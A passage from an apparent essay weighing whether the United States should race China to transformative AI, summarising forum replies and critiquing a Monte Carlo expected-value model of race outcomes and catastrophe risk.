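Most of the replies concern institutions or safety. One commenter expects American development to be more open to scrutiny and points to courts, voters and a free press as checks on anyone who tries to seize power. Another says China has far fewer people working on the risks of superintelligent AI. In China's favor, a commenter expects the CCP to share the wealth from AI more equally. Someone replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters could change their country's direction several times before lock-in.

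One reply does appeal to citizens' character, describing Americans as generous, tolerant and uninterested in empire. Its example is Wikipedia, which Americans created and donations support. The argument works only if, in the commenter's words, that impulse "runs from the people directly into the AGI". *D* depends on the same assumption, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. Another commenter has the opposite impression, that many Americans believe they know what is good for everyone else.

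One participant in the thread also questions how often anyone chooses between the two futures, and thinks the realistic choice is usually between an American lead of 6 to 12 months and one of 3 to 6 months. If the longer lead raised the chance of a US-steered future from 80 to 85 percent, it would be worth only 0.05 × 0.06, or 0.003, to an American evaluator in the middle case.

#### The Monte Carlo model

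A Monte Carlo model published on the Effective Altruism Forum evaluates whether the United States should race China to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. It draws many random values for each uncertain quantity. Extinction scores 0, and a future in which an international consortium develops the AI scores 1 on average. The table shows the author's average assumptions and the resulting expected values.

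| | United States wins a race | China wins a race | China goes first without a race | Consortium goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if there is no catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| Expected value | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

In the model, each country wins about half of the races, so racing has an expected value of about 0.754, compared with 0.722 if the United States steps aside. If the United States instead tries to persuade China to join a consortium, the expected value is 0.748 with a 10 percent chance of success and 0.774 with a 20 percent chance. The author concludes that persuasion is better than racing if it has at least a 20 percent chance of success, but the break-even point calculated from his averages is about 12 percent.

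The assumed difference in value between American-led and Chinese-led futures accounts for most of the case for racing. If all three national futures scored 0.95, racing's lead over stepping aside would fall from 0.033 to about 0.003.

That difference is the author's own judgment, based mainly on the two governments' conduct and on everyday life in China. He doubts that it matters much who holds power at a turning point in history, and repeats a remark that nobody walking around Europe today would notice if Carthage had defeated Rome. His uncertainty is also much larger than the difference. If the two values vary independently, his distributions imply about a 39 percent chance that a Chinese-led future would be better than an American-led one.

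The model also uses 1 for the value of a consortium-led future, whereas the value scale uses 1 for the best feasible future. If a consortium-led future would achieve only a tenth of what is feasible, the assumed difference of 0.15 after a race is only 0.015 on the value scale.

The risk of catastrophe could easily outweigh a difference of this size. In the model, an American victory has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but its author's own estimate is about 55 percent. Racing would be worse than stepping aside if it added just four percentage points to the assumed risk, whichever country won.
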